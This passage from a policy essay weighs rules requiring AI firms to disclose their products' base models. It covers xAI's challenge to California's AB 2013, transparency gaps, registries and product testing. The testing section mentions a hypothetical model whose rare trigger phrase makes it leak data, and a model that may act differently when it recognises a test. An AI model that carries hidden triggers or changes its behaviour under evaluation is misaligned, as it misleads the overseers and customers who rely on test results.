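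xAI had not shown that it was likely to win under that test, but Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that it would. He noted that further evidence might show that summaries of training data are of limited use to consumers, and that consumer curiosity alone generally isn't a substantial state interest. A state defending a lineage rule should therefore point to a specific use for the information, such as finding products that share a newly discovered flaw.

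xAI also complained that the law doesn't make clear whether it covers systems that a company licenses from others or builds on others' work. Bernal declined to decide, because xAI hadn't claimed to have any such system. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, so the question is no longer remote for Elon Musk's companies.

xAI appealed. California told the appeals court in July that AB 2013 regulates "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state. Its brief, summarised in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. xAI asked the judges to reverse Bernal's order on 18 November, and ten days later they had not published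 a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* AB 2013 remains in force.

On 9 November the same appeals court ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that large companies must still report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But the court held that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment: to report indirect emissions from sources a company doesn't own or control, and to report climate-related financial risks. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) calls the ruling a partial victory for the business groups that sued.

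The comparison with AI is loose, but it supports narrow rules. Naming the base model is rather like reporting purchased energy, because the company knows what it got from its supplier. Describing how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 would be closer to reporting indirect emissions, and predicting a model's future harms closer to reporting financial risk.

None of this restricts the European Union or other governments outside the United States.

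### Little effect

A disclosure rule could also be lawful and affordable but change nothing. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps between the aims of training-data disclosure rules and their results. Each gap has a counterpart in rules on model lineage.

A rule has a *specification gap* when the information it requires does not match its goal. An artist would need to search the training data to learn whether a model was trained on her drawings, but AB 2013 gives her only a summary of the datasets. A lineage rule would have the same gap if lawmakers wanted safer products but required only the base model's name. A rule meant to help customers find inherited flaws would also fall short if it accepted "Kimi" without a version. Lawmakers can avoid this gap by choosing the purpose first and then requiring only the information needed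 for it.

The *enforcement gap* is harder to close. Shen and colleagues treat American nutrition labels as a warning, since campaigners often call for "nutrition labels" for AI. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled food products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

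California would probably have to enforce AB 2013 through its general law on unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Customers can sue under that law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which would be hard for a Composer 2 customer to show if the product worked well.

Low penalties affect honesty in a predictable way. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches a company hiding its base, *F* the fine and *L* what the company expects to lose by naming the base. Leaving reputation aside, the company saves money by staying silent whenever

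*qF* < *L*

If the fine is $2,500, even certain detection (*q* = 1) won't deter a company that expects to lose one $10,000 contract by disclosing. With a fine of $1 million, a detection rate of just over 1% would be enough. Shen and colleagues add that honest disclosure can expose a company to other lawsuits, for instance over copyright, which increases *L*. A company that has broken its base model's licence would have a similar reason to stay silent.

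False claims about a model's base are easier to detect than false claims about its training data. Outsiders who have both models' weights can often tell whether one was built on the other, while nobody can reliably reconstruct a dataset from a finished model. Competitors have a motive to check. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over misleading claims about pomegranate juice, and the head of Sionic AI challenged Upstage over the origin of its Solar Open model. The accusation against Upstage rested on a misleading statistic, though, so competitors can't replace an agency with the skill to judge the evidence.

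The *impact gap* is the gap between publishing information and changing what people do. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found most people neither understand nor use the information disclosure laws produce. Few Composer 2 users would read a list of training stages, and many wouldn't recognise the name Kimi K2.5.

But a lineage record can help people who never read it. One person in a bank's security team can search for an affected base and protect everyone who works there, and a researcher can test a popular base on behalf of its users. Food labels depend much more on each shopper's choice. The objection therefore counts mainly against long documents for the general public, and less against a short, standard entry that software can search. Shen and colleagues themselves want to improve the design of transparency rules rather than end them.

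### Testing the product instead of its ancestry

1. A customer needs to know how the finished product behaves.
2. A test of the product measures this directly, while its ancestry only helps to predict it.
3. The prediction is often poor.
4. The law should therefore require tests of the product and leave its ancestry alone.

This is an objection to requiring disclosure of the base model's name and the record of training changes, but it supports requiring safety evaluations. It is hard to combine with the objection about burden, because it would replace the cheapest disclosure with the most expensive one.

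Good evidence supports the third premise. For example, the two Aloe medical models were about equally unsafe, although the general models in their families differed in safety. A hospital that had to choose between results from a good test of the finished model and the name of its base model should choose the test results.

The weak point is the second premise, because a test covers only a sample of what a product can do. If a model passes *n* tests without a single failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about

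3 / *n*

with 95% confidence, assuming that the tests resemble real use. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could be 0.3%. Airbnb's support model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, so a 0.3% rate would mean 240 failures daily.

Rare triggers are a bigger problem. Suppose the phrase that made the invented Alder model leak data appears in one request in ten million. A set of 1,000 ordinary test prompts would have about a 0.01% chance of including it. More testing of the same kind would hardly help, but a tester who knew the base model and the phrase another researcher had found could check for it in a minute.

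A test result also isn't updated after the test, whereas people go on discovering flaws in popular base models for years. A customer who knows a product's lineage can apply each discovery to it, even if the product has already passed its tests. A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro may have done. Product tests are still the better guide to ordinary behaviour, but they can't replace a lineage record.

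### Narrower rules

Lawmakers could answer some of these objections by requiring less, by telling fewer people or by covering fewer companies.

| Rule | Objections it meets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Name the exact base only | Burden, most trade secrets and most of the speech problem | What changed in training and how the product behaves; the stigma remains |
| Tell customers only | Trade secrets and stigma, in part | Checks by outside researchers and fair public rankings |
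| Confidential government registry | Trade secrets and public stigma | Customers' ability to look up a product for themselves |
| Fact sheets from base developers only | Burden and missing knowledge | Any link between a product and its base |
| Only products with many users or high revenue | Burden on small firms | Small products in sensitive fields |
| Only products with a lot of added compute | Burden on firms that make light changes | Harmful changes that take little compute |
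| Safety tests of the product only | Doubts about the value of ancestry | Warnings about flaws that someone finds later |

#### Who receives the information

A rule that requires disclosure only to customers works best for products with few buyers. A company that sells a medical model to a dozen hospitals can name the base model in a confidential contract. Cursor sells to anyone with a payment card, including its competitors, so its customers would soon make the name public. The rule would also leave out people who never signed a contract, such as patients or the guests who write to Airbnb.

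A registry could let officials see the information without making it public. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database of the most capable models, which it compares to government registers of medical devices and chemicals. Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, its training compute and data, a general description of its design, and the results of any tests the developer had run. A model wouldn't have to pass a test to be registered.

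This registry would need changes to be useful for tracing lineage. The proposal's summary of the required information doesn't include a parent model. To save work, the proposal would let developers update information for only the most capable models in each family, but an inherited flaw can be just as serious in a small model. The registry would also cover only models more advanced than those available in September 2024, so it would miss most medical fine-tunes.

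A registry could solve part of the warning problem if it had wider coverage and a field for the parent model. In the Alder example, an official could have looked up every model derived from Alder and contacted the clinics that used Larch. This would have worked only if someone had registered Cedar with its correct parent and officials had acted quickly. The registry would also put a list of vulnerable products in one place, and attackers would want to steal it.

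McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to register their models, and requiring companies that use these models to check that they are registered. The second measure could restrict the use of derived models as well as require disclosure. If Moonshot had declined to register Kimi K2.5, Cursor might have been unable to use it lawfully, no matter how much Cursor disclosed about its own work.

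Confidentiality also wouldn't remove the constitutional question in the United States. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit observed that confidentiality may reduce the burden on companies but makes reports less useful for informing the public. A confidential registry could help officials send warnings, but it wouldn't help a customer who mistakenly believes that a company trained its model from scratch.

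#### Which companies have to disclose

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), consider who should be responsible for the risks of modified models. Rules that cover only the original, or upstream, developer can fail because downstream developers can add dangerous abilities or weaken safeguards. But downstream developers are numerous and varied, and regulating all of them directly could be impractical and discourage useful work. The alternatives they discuss include making upstream developers limit the risks of later modification, clarifying when downstream developers are liable for harm, and issuing voluntary guidance. They expect that rules for upstream developers will be necessary, and think that rules for downstream developers may also be justified where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

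Their caution applies mostly to safety duties. An upstream developer can test how easily someone could remove its model's safeguards, but it can't test products that don't exist yet. It also can't list every model that others derive from open weights, so only the downstream developer can reliably say what its product started from. An upstream developer could require disclosure through its licence, as Meta does with "Built with Llama", but then a customer's access to the information would depend on which licence the upstream developer chose.

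A threshold would spare most small firms, but its effect depends on what it measures. Compute is a poor way to decide which products need safety testing, as the fine-tuning experiments showed. The number of users is better, since a fault in a popular product affects more people, but a threshold based on users would still miss a model that three hospitals use to check drug doses. Lawmakers could cover such cases by also requiring tests for a short list of sensitive uses, such as medicine, however few users a product has.

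A requirement to name the base model hardly needs a threshold, because complying takes so little effort. The exception is for hobbyists who upload a fine-tune for others to try, who could comply fully by filling in the existing `base_model` field on Hugging Face.
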